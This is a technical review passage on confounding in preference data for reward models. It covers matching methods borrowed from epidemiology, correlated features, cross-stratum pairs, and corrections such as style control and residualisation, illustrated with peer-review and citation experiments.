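Even if two answers differed only in quality, the label would depend on who compared them. The same person judges both answers, so a judge's generosity toward every answer doesn't affect the label, but the judge's taste does, because it determines which differences between the answers matter.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the problem in the language of medical trials. The prompt and its two answers are like a treatment, and the label is like the outcome. Every judge would give some label to every possible pair, but the dataset records only the labels for the pairs that this judge saw. A reward model has to predict the missing ones. It can do so reliably if two main conditions hold:

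- Unconfoundedness means that the pair a judge sees is unrelated to how that judge would label pairs in general. This holds if developers assign prompts to judges at random. It fails if people write their own prompts and what they ask about goes together with what they like.
- Overlap means that every relevant combination has some chance of occurring in the data. If judges have different aims, each kind of judge must have some chance of seeing every kind of pair.

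Under these conditions, the share of the pair's judges who preferred A is, on average, what it would be if everybody had judged the pair.

Overlap across all possible texts is impossible, because nobody can collect labels for every one. The paper therefore requires overlap only in the features that affect the label, such as truthfulness, tone and type of task. A reward model can then score a new answer based on earlier answers with the same features. This works only if the features include everything that matters to the judges.

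Unconfoundedness and overlap can fail separately. Unconfoundedness fails when medical experts write and judge their own questions. If no patient judges an answer to a medical question, overlap fails as well, and the data can't show what patients would want. Random assignment would fix both problems, but it wouldn't help if every truthful answer in the data also followed instructions well.

### When two good features nearly always agree

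Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's first experiment tests this last case. They used UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and for following instructions, and defined the true reward as

r = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction following

The answer with the higher r received the "better" label. The reward model's training data included the text and the label, but not the two scores. The researchers built four training sets of 15,000 pairs each. The correlation between the two answers' difference in truthfulness and their difference in instruction following was 0 in the first set and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in the other three.

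Each reward model was tested on new pairs with the same correlation as the training pairs, and then on shifted pairs in which the two features always disagreed: one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. The second column gives an estimate of how many training pairs had this disagreement, assuming normally distributed differences.

| Correlation in training | Training pairs in which the features disagree | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on shifted pairs |
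|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The reward model can learn how much each feature counts only from pairs in which the features favor different answers, because any positive weights give the right label when they favor the same one. At a correlation of 0.9, the features favor different answers in only about one training pair in seven, so the model can get the weights badly wrong without losing much accuracy on similar pairs.

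Even without any correlation in training, accuracy is 4.8 points lower on shifted pairs than on similar pairs (first row), because each answer in a shifted pair is better in one respect. As the correlation rises to 0.9, accuracy falls by another 6.7 points on shifted pairs but by only 1.7 on similar pairs, so a developer who tested only on similar pairs would hardly notice the problem.

In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation between the two features is 0.63, so the third row is close to what an ordinary training set would give. Both features are part of the true reward, so neither is a confounder here. Length or jargon can cause the same trouble when it nearly always accompanies something people do value.

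### When the prompt reveals the judge's aim

The second experiment adds confounding. In one part of Anthropic's data, judges chose the more helpful answer, mostly to ordinary requests. In the other part, they chose the less harmful answer, mostly to prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. The type of prompt is therefore correlated with the judge's aim. The researchers used an extended version of the data with artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as which answer to a harmful request is more helpful.

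The experiment varied how often the prompt type matched the judge's aim, from 50% of training pairs, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data. All the reward models had access to the judge's aim. The base model received it as an additional input. A second design, called multihead, first built a shared internal summary of the text and then computed a separate reward for each aim.

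The third design, the adversarial model, added another network trained to predict the judge's aim from the main model's internal summary. Training rewarded the main model when those predictions were wrong, which could happen if it removed signs of the prompt type from the summary. The main model also had to predict the labels, which encouraged it to keep the features that affect preferences.

The table gives the accuracy on mismatched cases, such as a helpfulness judgment about a harmful request:

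| Training pairs in which prompt type matches the judge's aim | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial model helps most when mismatched pairs are uncommon but still present. At 80%, its gain over the base model is larger than the base model's drop from 50% to 80%. At 100%, the best of the three designs scores just under 55%, and the adversarial model scores lowest. No training pair then shows which answer to a harmful request a judge looking for helpfulness would prefer, and changing the network can't supply that information.

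This problem does not show up in accuracy on matched cases. For the adversarial model, that accuracy rises from 66.3% at 50% to 68.4% at 100%, even though the reward model is least reliable on other cases at 100%.

The adversarial method also requires information about each judge's aim, which companies that collect comparisons from their users rarely have. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people for short reasons or inferring their aims from other information about them. Hiding the prompt type can also do harm, because the type sometimes affects what makes an answer good. A model that can't distinguish a summary from a piece of creative writing can't apply the right standard of concision to each.

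The researchers would prefer to fix the data by assigning prompts to judges at random and by generating answers that differ in one chosen feature. Random assignment breaks the link between what people ask and what they like, but people then judge answers to questions they didn't ask. For example, a patient may not know which of two answers to a specialist's question is correct, and may choose the one that sounds more confident.

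## What does matching fail to control, and what does it throw away?

Statisticians have used matching since the 1940s to judge treatments without a randomised experiment. They compare people who received a treatment with similar people who did not. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010) reviews these methods, and many of the problems it describes also affect preference pairs. Matched case-control studies are even more similar to preference comparisons. In these studies, researchers pair someone who has a disease with a similar person who doesn't and look for differences in their histories. The winner of a preference pair corresponds to the patient. Conditional logistic regression, the usual way to analyse such one-to-one pairs, has the same formula as Bradley-Terry training.

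### Attributes that nobody matched on

A dataset's builder can match only on recorded variables, so two posts from the same stratum may still differ in their authors' fame. Stuart reports that studies matching on a few "predictors of convenience", such as basic demographics, generally do poorly. For posts and papers, the convenient predictors are topic and date.

Stuart points out that matching also partly controls for any unrecorded attribute that correlates with the matched ones. If famous authors mostly write about a few topics, two posts on the same topic will tend to have similarly famous authors. But large differences can remain. If topic and date together have a correlation of 0.6 with fame, they account for 36% of its variance (0.6²). The other 64% remains within matched pairs, so the typical difference in fame shrinks by only 20% (√0.64 = 0.8).

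Removing one confounder also gives the others more influence over the label. Suppose that differences in quality and fame each have a standard deviation of 1, differences due to date have a standard deviation of 2, and all three are independent and normally distributed. The label then agrees with quality in 63% of random pairs, and with fame equally often. Exact matching on date raises both figures to 75%. The labels are better, but a reward model can also predict them more accurately by recognising famous authors.

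Stuart therefore advises matching on any variable that may affect both the treatment and the outcome, because leaving out an important confounder is usually worse than including an unnecessary variable. But every added variable makes good matches harder to find.

### Close matches and exact matches

Exact matches are scarce, so builders often accept near ones, such as posts made within an hour of each other. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) shows how a tolerance that looks strict can leave most of an effect in place.

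Naboulsi built a judge that looks at an answer's citations without checking that they exist. It was a logistic regression with four features: the number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible their authors and venues looked. After training on answers from one family of language models, it compared answers from another, OLMo-2. Each test pair had one answer from the base model, which had only learned to predict text, and one from the finished chatbot. Naboulsi then matched the test pairs on citation count:

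| Test pairs | Number of pairs | Judge prefers the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,600 | 85.78% |
| Citation counts differ by at most one | 2,283 | 78.76% |
| Citation counts are equal | 904 | 51.55% |

All three percentages come from the logistic regression. A second judge, based on the language model DeBERTa, picked the finished model in 87.24% of all pairs. Naboulsi did not keep that judge's weights, so there is no result for it at equal counts.

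A difference of one citation is large here, because the base model averaged 0.09 citations per answer and the finished model 1.31. The most common contrast was between no citations and one, and the tolerance allowed it. The table implies that 1,379 pairs differed by exactly one citation, and that the judge preferred the finished model in about 97% of them.

Naboulsi added the exact comparison after noticing this problem, and concluded that formatting and plausibility matter very little once the number of citations is fixed. The evidence for this is weak because 856 of the 904 pairs were ties, which count as half a win for each side. The finished model cited nothing in about 850 of its answers, so most ties were probably pairs in which neither answer had citations to format. In the 48 pairs without a tie, the judge favoured the finished model 38 times. Exact matching removed the effect of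 citation count, but it also removed nearly all the pairs that could have shown an effect of anything else.

A tolerance works better when it is small compared with the attribute's natural spread. Stuart cites a 1968 result by Cochran that sorting people into just five groups by one continuous attribute removes at least 90% of the bias it causes. The label can still favor the worse item in an individual pair. In the earlier forum example, differences in exposure were twice as large as differences in quality, and the label agreed with quality in 65% of random pairs. If the builder could sort the posts into five equal groups by exposure and pair them only within groups, agreement would rise to about 85% overall, but only to about 78% in the most and least exposed groups, where exposure varies most.

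Matching too strictly also throws away usable data. Stuart describes a 1947 study by Chapin that started with 671 people in one group and 523 in the other, and found only 23 pairs that agreed exactly on six attributes. The same happens with posts. In the earlier example, ten thousand posts in a hundred strata allowed 495,000 pairs. If the builder also matches on five levels of fame and five levels of length, and the posts spread evenly, there are 2,500 strata of four posts each. That leaves 15,000 pairs, or 3% of the original number.

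Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with *NAIPv2*, a reward model for scientific papers. They trained it on pairs of submissions to the ICLR conference, labelled by review scores, and compared several rules for choosing the pairs. The second column gives the chance that the model scores a random accepted paper above a random rejected one.

| What the two papers share | Accepted paper scores higher | Rank correlation with reviews |
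|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.9% | 0.400 |
| Year | 73.6% | 0.392 |
| Keyword | 55.6% | 0.007 |
| Topic cluster | 75.3% | 0.401 |
| Topic cluster and year | 78.2% | 0.432 |

Few papers shared a keyword because there were so many keywords, and the researchers attribute the poor result to the shortage of pairs. The topic clusters, which an algorithm formed from titles and abstracts, also worked best at a moderate size. Matching on both cluster and year gave the best result, a modest gain of 4.3 percentage points. The study of Scientific Judge lacks such a direct comparison with unmatched pairs. The gain could be larger for citations, which probably vary more between fields and years than review scores at one conference do.

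Stuart argues that discarding data often reduces precision only slightly. In a treatment study, the smaller group largely determines the precision, so researchers can drop surplus people from the larger one. Comparisons between similar people are also more precise. Preference pairs have no surplus group, so only the second reason applies to them.

Posts can also be matched on many attributes without agreeing on each one. In 1983, Rosenbaum and Rubin introduced the propensity score, the probability that a person receives the treatment given their recorded attributes. Treated and untreated people with the same score have the same mix of attributes on average, although any two of them may differ. Preference pairs have no single treatment, since two texts differ in countless ways. Hansen's prognostic score from 2008 fits them better. It predicts the outcome a person would have without the treatment.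 Similarly, someone building a reward model could predict each post's votes from its topic, date and author, then pair posts with equal predictions. A new post by a famous author might then be paired with an older one by an unknown author. This keeps more pairs than requiring agreement on every attribute, but any error in the predictions carries over into the labels.

### Rewards from separate strata

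Suppose every training pair consists of two algebra papers or two cell biology papers. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards in each pair. Now add a constant c to the reward of every cell biology paper and leave the algebra papers alone. In each cell biology pair, the difference becomes

(r(preferred) + c) − (r(rejected) + c) = r(preferred) − r(rejected)

The algebra pairs don't change either, so the loss is the same for every value of c, just as it is for Zhao's constants that depend only on the prompt. A small example shows the consequence:

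| Paper | Original reward | Reward with c = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cell biology, preferred | 5 | −5 |
| Cell biology, rejected | 3 | −7 |
| Algebra, preferred | 2 | 2 |
| Algebra, rejected | 1 | 1 |

The loss is 0.13 for the cell biology pair and 0.31 for the algebra pair in both columns, even though the original rewards rank both cell biology papers first and the new rewards rank them last.

*Poolwise* (2026) examines the same problem for reward models that select from answers to many different prompts. Depending on the constant added to each prompt's rewards, differences between prompts can account for anywhere from none to almost all of the variance in rewards, without changing the loss or the accuracy within prompts. High accuracy on same-prompt pairs is therefore no evidence that a reward model can compare answers across prompts.

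The proof also applies to any other attribute on which the pairs match exactly. If both answers in every pair have the same length, adding any function of length to the rewards doesn't change the loss. Such pairs contain no evidence about the effect of length, so a preference for long answers that the reward model learned elsewhere can survive training on them. LitBench's pairs do contain such evidence, because their stories differ in length and the longer one wins about half the time.

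### Can a shared network supply the missing scale?

Only pairs that cross strata can fix the constants from data. If every item has its own free reward, the rewards share a common zero only if comparisons link all the items, directly or through other items. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) credits Ford with establishing in 1957 when comparisons determine Bradley-Terry scores. Ford's condition is slightly stricter than linking all the items. For any division of the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten one from the other. If cell biology papers won every comparison with algebra papers, the loss would keep falling as the reward gap between the fields grew, so no finite gap would minimize it.

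Chatbot leaderboards easily meet this condition. Sun and colleagues mention one with 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons. But in a typical training set for a reward model, each answer appears in only one comparison, so the graph consists of thousands of disconnected pairs.

Reward models can still learn from such data because one network computes every reward from the text, rather than fitting a separate reward for each item. What the network learns about clarity from one pair therefore affects its scores for every other text. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a network recovers the true reward differences as the number of comparisons grows. However, the guarantee covers only pairs like those in the training data, so it doesn't extend to differences between fields that were never compared.

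To see what the network does with those differences, suppose the reward is a weighted sum of text features. Clarity varies within both fields, so the data determine its weight, which also applies when comparing an algebra paper with a cell biology paper. A feature that only identifies the field cancels in every pair, so the data never change its weight from its starting value. If that value is zero, papers from different fields get the same reward when their other features match. Those other features can also create an accidental gap between the fields. If algebra papers with more theorems tend to win, theorems get a positive weight, which puts cell biology papers at a disadvantage because they have none.

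Zhao and colleagues say that their shared network gives a consistent scale "in practice", although all their training pairs match on topic and year. Their results partly support this. The main test ranked papers from different topics together, and the scores would probably have done worse if there were large arbitrary gaps between topics. At NeurIPS, another conference, the predicted scores also rose from rejected papers to posters, spotlights and talks. But all these papers are about machine learning, and the main test covers a single year, so the results provide little evidence about comparing algebra with cell biology.

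Pairs that cross strata may also have more reliable labels. Sun and colleagues tested this with a simulated annotator that made more mistakes when two answers were closer in quality. In one of their calculations, the annotator labels 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly, compared with 72.5% of pairs from different prompts if average quality varies as much between prompts as quality varies within one.

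They then trained reward models on 40,000 pairs of each kind and used them for best-of-500 sampling. The models trained on pairs of answers to different prompts selected better answers, especially when answers to the same prompt were similar in quality. But the annotator was a reward model that scored answers to all prompts on a single scale. A person may find it much harder to say whether a good recipe is better than a good proof. Votes and citations provide many comparisons across strata, but these comparisons bring back the confounders that matching was meant to remove.

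### A narrower question

Suppose a paper's value is the value of its topic plus the value of its execution. When both papers in a pair share a topic, the topic's value cancels, so the reward model learns only about execution. It may then reward a careful study of a trivial question more than a rough but useful study of a new disease, and no training pair would correct this.

A reward model doesn't need to learn the value of different topics if the topic will also be fixed when someone uses the model, as in best-of-N sampling or when Scientific Judge compares ideas that follow from the same paper. But a funding agency dividing money between fields also needs to know how valuable the topics are, as does a researcher deciding which paper to build on.

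Even ideas that start from the same paper can differ in topic. One may apply a method to medicine while another refines its theory, and choosing the better direction is part of having a good idea. Pairs matched on a broad field keep some evidence about which directions are better, but matching on nearly identical abstracts removes most of it. A sensible rule is to match on what the candidates will share when the model is used, and to control other confounders by other means.

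Discarding items without a match narrows the question further. Stuart warns that a treatment effect becomes hard to interpret when many treated people have no match, because the result no longer describes the whole group. With preference pairs, unusual papers are the most likely to lack a match, and these may include the most original ones. Stuart also sees an advantage, because researchers who try to match can see where there is nothing to compare, whereas a regression can extrapolate across such gaps without warning.

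### Matching on a consequence of quality

Thorough answers tend to be long, so length is partly a consequence of quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that answers are rarely both complete and succinct. Suppose two answers have 200 words each, and one explains four steps while the other explains two and pads the rest. Comparing them shows whether people prefer the denser answer, but not whether they would prefer a complete 400-word answer to a 200-word one that leaves out half the steps.

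Epidemiologists call this overadjustment. In an influential 2009 paper, Schisterman and colleagues wrote that it typically makes an effect look smaller. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can also exaggerate or reverse the effect. In the paper's simulation, higher education raised the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall, even though it lowered the risk somewhat by reducing smoking. Holding smoking fixed removed this benefit from the estimate, and the apparent increase in risk rose to 13 points.

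Length can work in the same way. Suppose thoroughness adds 3 points to an answer's reward through its content, and also makes the answer longer:

| Readers' view of the extra length | Effect through length | Total effect of thoroughness | Effect in length-matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| They like it | +1 | +4 | +3 |
| They mildly dislike it | −1 | +2 | +3 |
| They strongly dislike it | −4 | −1 | +3 |

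In the last row, a policy trained with the reward model would learn to write thorough answers that readers find too long. The matched figure is the right one only if answer length is fixed in advance.

Stuart's rule is never to match on anything the treatment may have affected. This rule is hard to apply to length, because thoroughness and padding both make answers longer. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT pairs for length, the reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance. The balancing may have removed some evidence of thoroughness along with the bias.

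### Matching on a common effect

Matching can also create a bias that wasn't there before. Suppose half of all papers are good and half have famous authors, and the two are unrelated. A conference accepts any paper that is good, famous or both. Quality adds 1 point to a paper's citation score and fame adds 2. If two papers differ in quality, there are four equally common combinations:

| Good paper's author | Poor paper's author | Which has more citations? | Conference's decision |
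|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Unknown | Good paper | Accepts only the good paper |
| Unknown | Famous | Poor paper | Accepts both |
| Famous | Unknown | Good paper | Accepts only the good paper |
| Famous | Famous | Good paper | Accepts both |

Without matching, citations identify the better paper in three of the four cases. If the builder pairs only papers that received the same decision, the first and third rows disappear, and citations identify the better paper in one of the two remaining cases. This happens because quality and fame both affect acceptance. A poor paper needs a famous author to get in, so among accepted papers, fame becomes a sign of lower quality while still attracting citations.

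Selecting pairs by their outcome carries a similar risk, and Stuart advises against using outcomes in matching at all. Preference datasets are often filtered by outcome anyway. Requiring a minimum score gap, or requiring that the later comment win, uses the votes to decide which pairs to keep.

Matching on an attribute that isn't a confounder usually does less harm. On a programming forum, the programming language might affect an answer's length but have no other effect on its votes. *A simulation study on matched case-control designs* finds that matching on such an attribute creates a bias, but that adjusting for the attribute in the analysis removes the bias with some loss of precision. Bradley-Terry training on matched pairs already makes this adjustment, because it compares items only within each pair. The main drawback is that the two answers are more alike in length, so each pair provides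 less information about the effect of length.

Leaving a true confounder unmatched can cause a larger error than matching on it. *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies* describes simulations by Breslow in which the matching attribute was related to both the suspected cause and the disease. Matching made the cause's effect look somewhat weaker than it was, but choosing the comparison group at random exaggerated the effect by a larger amount.

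## When do absolute scores or statistical adjustment do better than matched pairs?

Matched pairs contain no evidence about how items from different strata compare, and items without a match drop out of the data. Training on absolute scores avoids both problems. A compromise that also avoids them is to estimate the effects of topic, date or length, remove them from the scores, and then compare any two items.

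### What absolute scores keep, and how they drift

A reward model trained on absolute scores uses regression to predict a number, such as a review score of 6 or a count of 40 citations. Every scored item is a training example, however unusual it is, and papers from algebra and cell biology are on the same scale from the start.

Absolute scores also preserve the size of each difference, which is lost when a pair is labelled only with its winner. Bradley-Terry training normally infers that size from how often the weaker item wins, but a pair labelled by citation counts has the same winner every time. The model can then learn the size only indirectly, by pooling evidence from papers with similar text.

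The weakness of absolute scores is that the same number can mean different things. Ten citations are a lot for a recent algebra paper and few for an old one in cell biology. Raters also differ in strictness, even when they are language models. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, trained a language model to propose research ideas, first by imitating published ideas and then by reinforcement learning. Three other models judged whether each proposal was impactful relative to a published idea with the same goal. The table gives the share that each judge accepted:

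| Judge | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |

GPT-4.1 accepted more ideas from the untrained model than GPT-4o accepted from the fully trained one, so pooling their verdicts would confuse the quality of ideas with the leniency of judges. But all three judges accepted the fully trained model's ideas most often, so comparing the models within any one judge's verdicts gives the same winner. The judges agreed less about the other two versions, as GPT-4o ranked the untrained model above the one trained by imitation.

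### Direct comparisons on peer review

The most useful test of scores against pairs comes from NAIPv2, a reward model that rates papers and gained 4.3 points when its pairs were matched on topic and year. Zhao and colleagues had 24,276 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2025 and tested on 1,029 of those from 2025. They also trained a model to predict review scores directly, and another that reads two papers together and picks the better one. The second column gives each model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random accepted paper above a random rejected one.

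| Training method | AUC | Rank correlation with reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Predict each paper's score | 63.3% | 0.237 |
| Read two papers together, pick the better | 72.0% | 0.351 |
| Score papers singly, train on unrestricted pairs | 73.9% | 0.400 |
| Score papers singly, train on matched pairs | 78.2% | 0.432 |

Switching from regression on scores to unrestricted pairs raised AUC by 10.6 points, more than twice the gain from matching. Zhao and colleagues attribute regression's poor result to review scales that shift between topics and years. That can't be the whole explanation, because unrestricted pairs also compare raw scores across topics and years. The test papers also come from a single year, so a wrong estimate of that year's average score wouldn't change their order.

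Another reason pairwise training probably helped is that its loss depends only on the order and spacing of the scores, while the regression loss also penalizes errors in their overall level, which neither measure in the table counts. The regression model also used an older system's design, so the comparison may not be entirely fair. Starting with the easier pairs explains only about one point of the final result.

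NAIPv2 uses pairs only for training and then scores each paper individually, which keeps one practical advantage of absolute scores. Ranking a thousand papers takes a thousand model runs, while the model that processes two papers together needs many thousands of comparisons.

Errors in the scores also carry over to the pairs built from them. ICLR reviewers state how confident they are, and Zhao and colleagues treated each rating as a noisy measurement of the paper's quality, with less noise when the reviewer was more confident. Labels based on the resulting estimate gave an AUC of 78.2%, against 75.3% for labels based on the plain average. This gain of 2.9 points is not much smaller than the gain from matching.

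According to Zhao and colleagues, Höpner and colleagues found in 2025 that pairwise ranking was feasible for citation counts but unreliable for review scores. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, also report that several attempts to improve those results had little success. They did better by training a language model with 7 billion parameters to compare the titles and abstracts of two ICLR papers, then combining the results into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model.

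Zheng and colleagues report an average improvement of 21.8% over DeepReview-14B, a larger model trained to write reviews and scores. About half of that average, which covers eight measures, comes from one measure that concerns only the top 20 papers. The two systems' rank correlations with the reviewers were almost equal, at 0.409 and 0.401. The systems also started from different language models and were trained differently, so the result is weak evidence about whether pairs work better than scores.

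The same work has a more informative experiment on which papers to pair:

| Training pairs | AUC | Rank correlation with reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Similar papers and random papers | 74.1% | 0.409 |
| Similar papers only | 68.2% | 0.360 |
| Random papers only | 67.7% | 0.353 |

The mixture of similar and random pairs was clearly best, although removing one kind of pair may also have left the model with fewer pairs to learn from. The model can learn fine distinctions from pairs of similar papers, and random pairs supply the comparisons between topics that matched pairs lack. The random pairs carried little risk of confounding here because all the papers were submitted to one conference in one year. Random pairs of papers from different fields and decades, labelled by citations, would have brought in far more confounding.

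It is less clear that comparing is better than scoring for a language model without special training. Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT judge ICLR papers both ways and got almost the same AUC, 65.5% for comparisons and 65.4% for single scores. Lin, Peng and Fang (2024), in *Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models for Novelty Assessment in Scholarly Publications*, found comparisons much better when GPT-4o-mini judged the novelty of computer science papers. But they assumed that the later paper in each pair was the more novel one, so age, which is normally a confounder, became the label. A model could succeed by recognising recent vocabulary, which is easier with an older paper alongside. Their best method also gave the model similar papers and told it to treat later average dates as a sign of novelty.

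### When should pairs cross prompts or topics?

Sun and colleagues found that reward models learned more from pairs of answers to different prompts than from pairs of answers to the same prompt. A further experiment suggests why. They took ten answers to each prompt and selected either the two of middling quality or the best and the worst. Same-prompt pairs of middling answers often produced a useless reward model, and pairing answers across prompts helped a lot, but it made little difference when they used the best and worst answers.

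The benefit therefore comes mainly from larger differences in quality, which a simulated annotator judges more reliably. Two randomly drawn answers to one prompt were about as close in quality as the two middling ones, so the pairs in ordinary datasets are probably also hard to judge reliably. Choosing the best and worst answers would solve this, but the developer would already need a good reward model to find them.

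Crossing strata adds real differences in quality, but with votes or citations it also adds confounding. Let Q be the variance of the quality difference within matched pairs, and N the variance of everything else that affects their labels. Suppose that crossing strata adds B to the first and C to the second. If all these parts are independent and normally distributed, crossing makes the labels more reliable only when

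B / C > Q / N

In other words, the strata have to differ more in quality, relative to the confounders, than items within a stratum do. The table shows the share of labels that agree with quality when Q, N and B all equal 1:

| Pairs | Confounding added (C) | Label agrees with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | – | 75% |
| Across strata | 0 | 80% |
| Across strata | 1 | 75% |
| Across strata | 8 | 64% |

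The simulated annotator fits the second row because it applied one standard to every prompt. Citations from distant fields are closer to the last row.

Sun and colleagues also tried dropping the pairs after labelling. They marked each answer as a winner or a loser and trained a classifier to predict this from the prompt and that answer alone. The classifier did better than Bradley-Terry training when many labels were wrong, and worse when fewer than 10% were.

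When pairs are matched by field, half of the items in every field are winners, so a classifier that can recognise the field will learn to give each field an average winning chance of 50%. This puts the fields on a common scale, which Bradley-Terry training on the same pairs would leave undetermined. But the scale is valid only if the average item is equally good in every field.

### Correcting scores for field and age

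The same assumption underlies the usual corrections for citation counts. One correction divides a paper's count by the average for its field and year. By the Scopus averages, a 2014 cell biology paper with 111 citations and a 2014 algebra paper with 19 both have about twice their field's average, so they get about the same score. Another correction uses percentiles, so a paper cited more often than 90% of papers from its field and year gets a score of 90. Percentiles also remove differences in spread, but they shrink the gap between a very successful paper and an extraordinary one.

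After either correction, a developer can pair papers from different fields or train directly on the corrected scores. But if one field really produces more important work, the correction removes that difference from the scores. Small groups are also a problem because a paper's percentile among ten others depends heavily on which ten they are.

Kale and colleagues used a simpler correction for their reward model. They divided each computer science paper's citations by its age in years and sorted the results into five levels, with boundaries at about 0.3, 5, 15 and 40 citations a year. They argue that binary pairs like those of Scientific Judge "dilute" the information in citation counts. Their model reads a research goal and an idea, without the paper's results, and predicts the level. It predicted the exact level 48.0% of the time and was within one level 90.6% of the time, with a rank correlation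 of 0.756 between predicted and true levels. GPT-5, without training on the task, predicted the exact level 27.7% of the time, with a correlation of 0.402.

These results look strong partly because the sample contained similar numbers of papers from each level. About one in six had at least 40 citations a year, which is very rare among ordinary papers. Telling such papers from uncited ones is much easier than ranking a typical collection of papers.

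Dividing citations by age assumes that papers gather citations at a steady rate, but the Scopus averages for AI suggest they don't. The average paper from 2014 has collected about 3.3 citations a year and the average paper from 2020 about 6, so the two fall on different levels. Kale and colleagues balanced their sample across years as well as levels, so recognising a paper's age should have helped the reward model little. But a given level was still harder to reach for papers from some years than from others. Comparing two papers from the same year requires no assumption about how citations accumulate.

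The correction also does not remove differences between topics within computer science. Each paper supplied one goal and one idea, so the training data never showed two ideas for the same goal with different outcomes. A reward model could do well by recognising popular goals and making little use of the ideas. Kale and colleagues criticise Scientific Judge's pairs because topic popularity can influence the result, but their own labels have the same weakness.

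Reinforcement learning partly protects against this, because it compares four ideas for one goal, and the goal's popularity affects all four equally. But if the reward model assigns all four the same level, they get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. Five levels keep more of the citation scale than a single pair does, but they are coarse for choosing between similar ideas.

An earlier system by Zhao and colleagues used citation scores adjusted for field and time. On the ICLR test, it ranked accepted papers above rejected ones only 60.5% of the time. Citations don't measure what reviewers value, even after adjusting for these two confounders.

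### Adding style features to the comparison

Another approach leaves the labels alone and adds the confounder to the Bradley-Terry formula. For length, this gives

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + β × (length of A − length of B))

The coefficient β captures the effect of length, and the developer then ranks items by r alone. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots this way, with terms for length and formatting, and calls the method "style control".

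The method works well on a leaderboard, where r is one fixed number for each chatbot. The same chatbot writes both long and short answers, so the data can show how much length helps. A reward model is different because it reads the text and can work out the length for itself. For any number c,

r(x) + β × length = (r(x) + c × length) + (β − c) × length

The predictions are the same whether the reward or the separate term captures the preference for length, so the training data can't determine how much of it ends up in each. The developer needs a further restriction, such as the small second model that Shen and colleagues trained alongside the main one. Balancing the pairs, as LitBench does, avoids the problem because length no longer predicts the winner.

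Even on a leaderboard, the formula assumes that an extra hundred words have the same effect in every answer. If they help an explanation but spoil a joke, a single coefficient corrects too much for some prompts and too little for others.

### Stratify, strip or residualise

Spangher and colleagues ran the broadest test of statistical adjustment, using 2.8 million texts for 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, from mathematics to humour. The labels include votes, citations, prizes, and editors' decisions. For each task, they trained a language model on the full texts and compared it with models that used only written criteria or computer programs. They wanted to find out how much of people's preferences is hard to put into words, so they had to make sure the full-text model wasn't just using spurious features, which predict the label without reflecting quality.

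Their models learn from single texts, so a shared topic or date doesn't cancel as it does in a matched pair. The researchers therefore looked for spurious features in three ways:

- They scrambled the words of each text. If a supposed measure of pacing still predicts the label, it must be picking up something else, such as vocabulary or length. They also checked which short strings of characters best predicted the label.
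- They compared texts that were alike on a known confounder, such as length or date. A feature that stops predicting the label in this comparison had been standing in for the confounder.
- They asked a language model whether each feature concerned the quality of the work or the circumstances in which someone selected or recorded it.

As a check on these tests, a footnote mark was added to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones. The mark alone predicted popularity with an AUC of 0.70, which fell to 0.50, or chance, when the jokes being compared either all had the mark or all lacked it. The scrambling test did not detect the mark, but the other tests did, and they wrongly flagged none of 112 genuine measures of quality.

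The statistical tests were much less sensitive to natural features. They flagged only six of the 68 features that ended up on the spurious list for jokes, and the language model's judgment decided the rest. Some of these judgments are debatable. For acceptance at ICLR, the list includes grammatical slips, frequent use of the passive voice and a link to a public code repository in the abstract, though a link to code may also mean that other people can check the work.

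Spangher and colleagues then chose one of three treatments for each spurious feature. If it occurred in more than 60% of the texts, they stratified, which means training and testing models within groups that were alike on it, such as stories of similar length. If it was easy to delete, such as a web address or a notice from a bot, they stripped it from every text. They dealt with the remaining features by residualisation, which subtracts from a model's score the part that the spurious features predict:

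corrected score = original score − score predicted from the spurious features

They estimated the prediction on one part of the data and applied it to another, so that it couldn't fit the accidents of the texts it was correcting. The table shows the effect of residualisation on five tasks:

| Task | Spurious features | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes for stories | 70 | 0.792 | 0.737 |
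| Citations of papers | 57 | 0.884 | 0.773 |
| Upvotes for jokes | 58 | 0.747 | 0.641 |
| Acceptance at ICLR | 43 | 0.777 | 0.654 |
| Press coverage of company announcements | 23 | 0.774 | 0.729 |

For stories, the strongest spurious features were short paragraphs, line breaks and the amount of dialogue punctuation. The full-text model's AUC fell as the researchers removed more features, but levelled off at about 0.73 or 0.74. The model based on written criteria reached only 0.665, so the full-text model had evidently learned something beyond both the criteria and the listed features. The result looks worse for ICLR acceptance, where the 43 spurious features alone reached an AUC of 0.690, higher than the full-text model's AUC after the correction.

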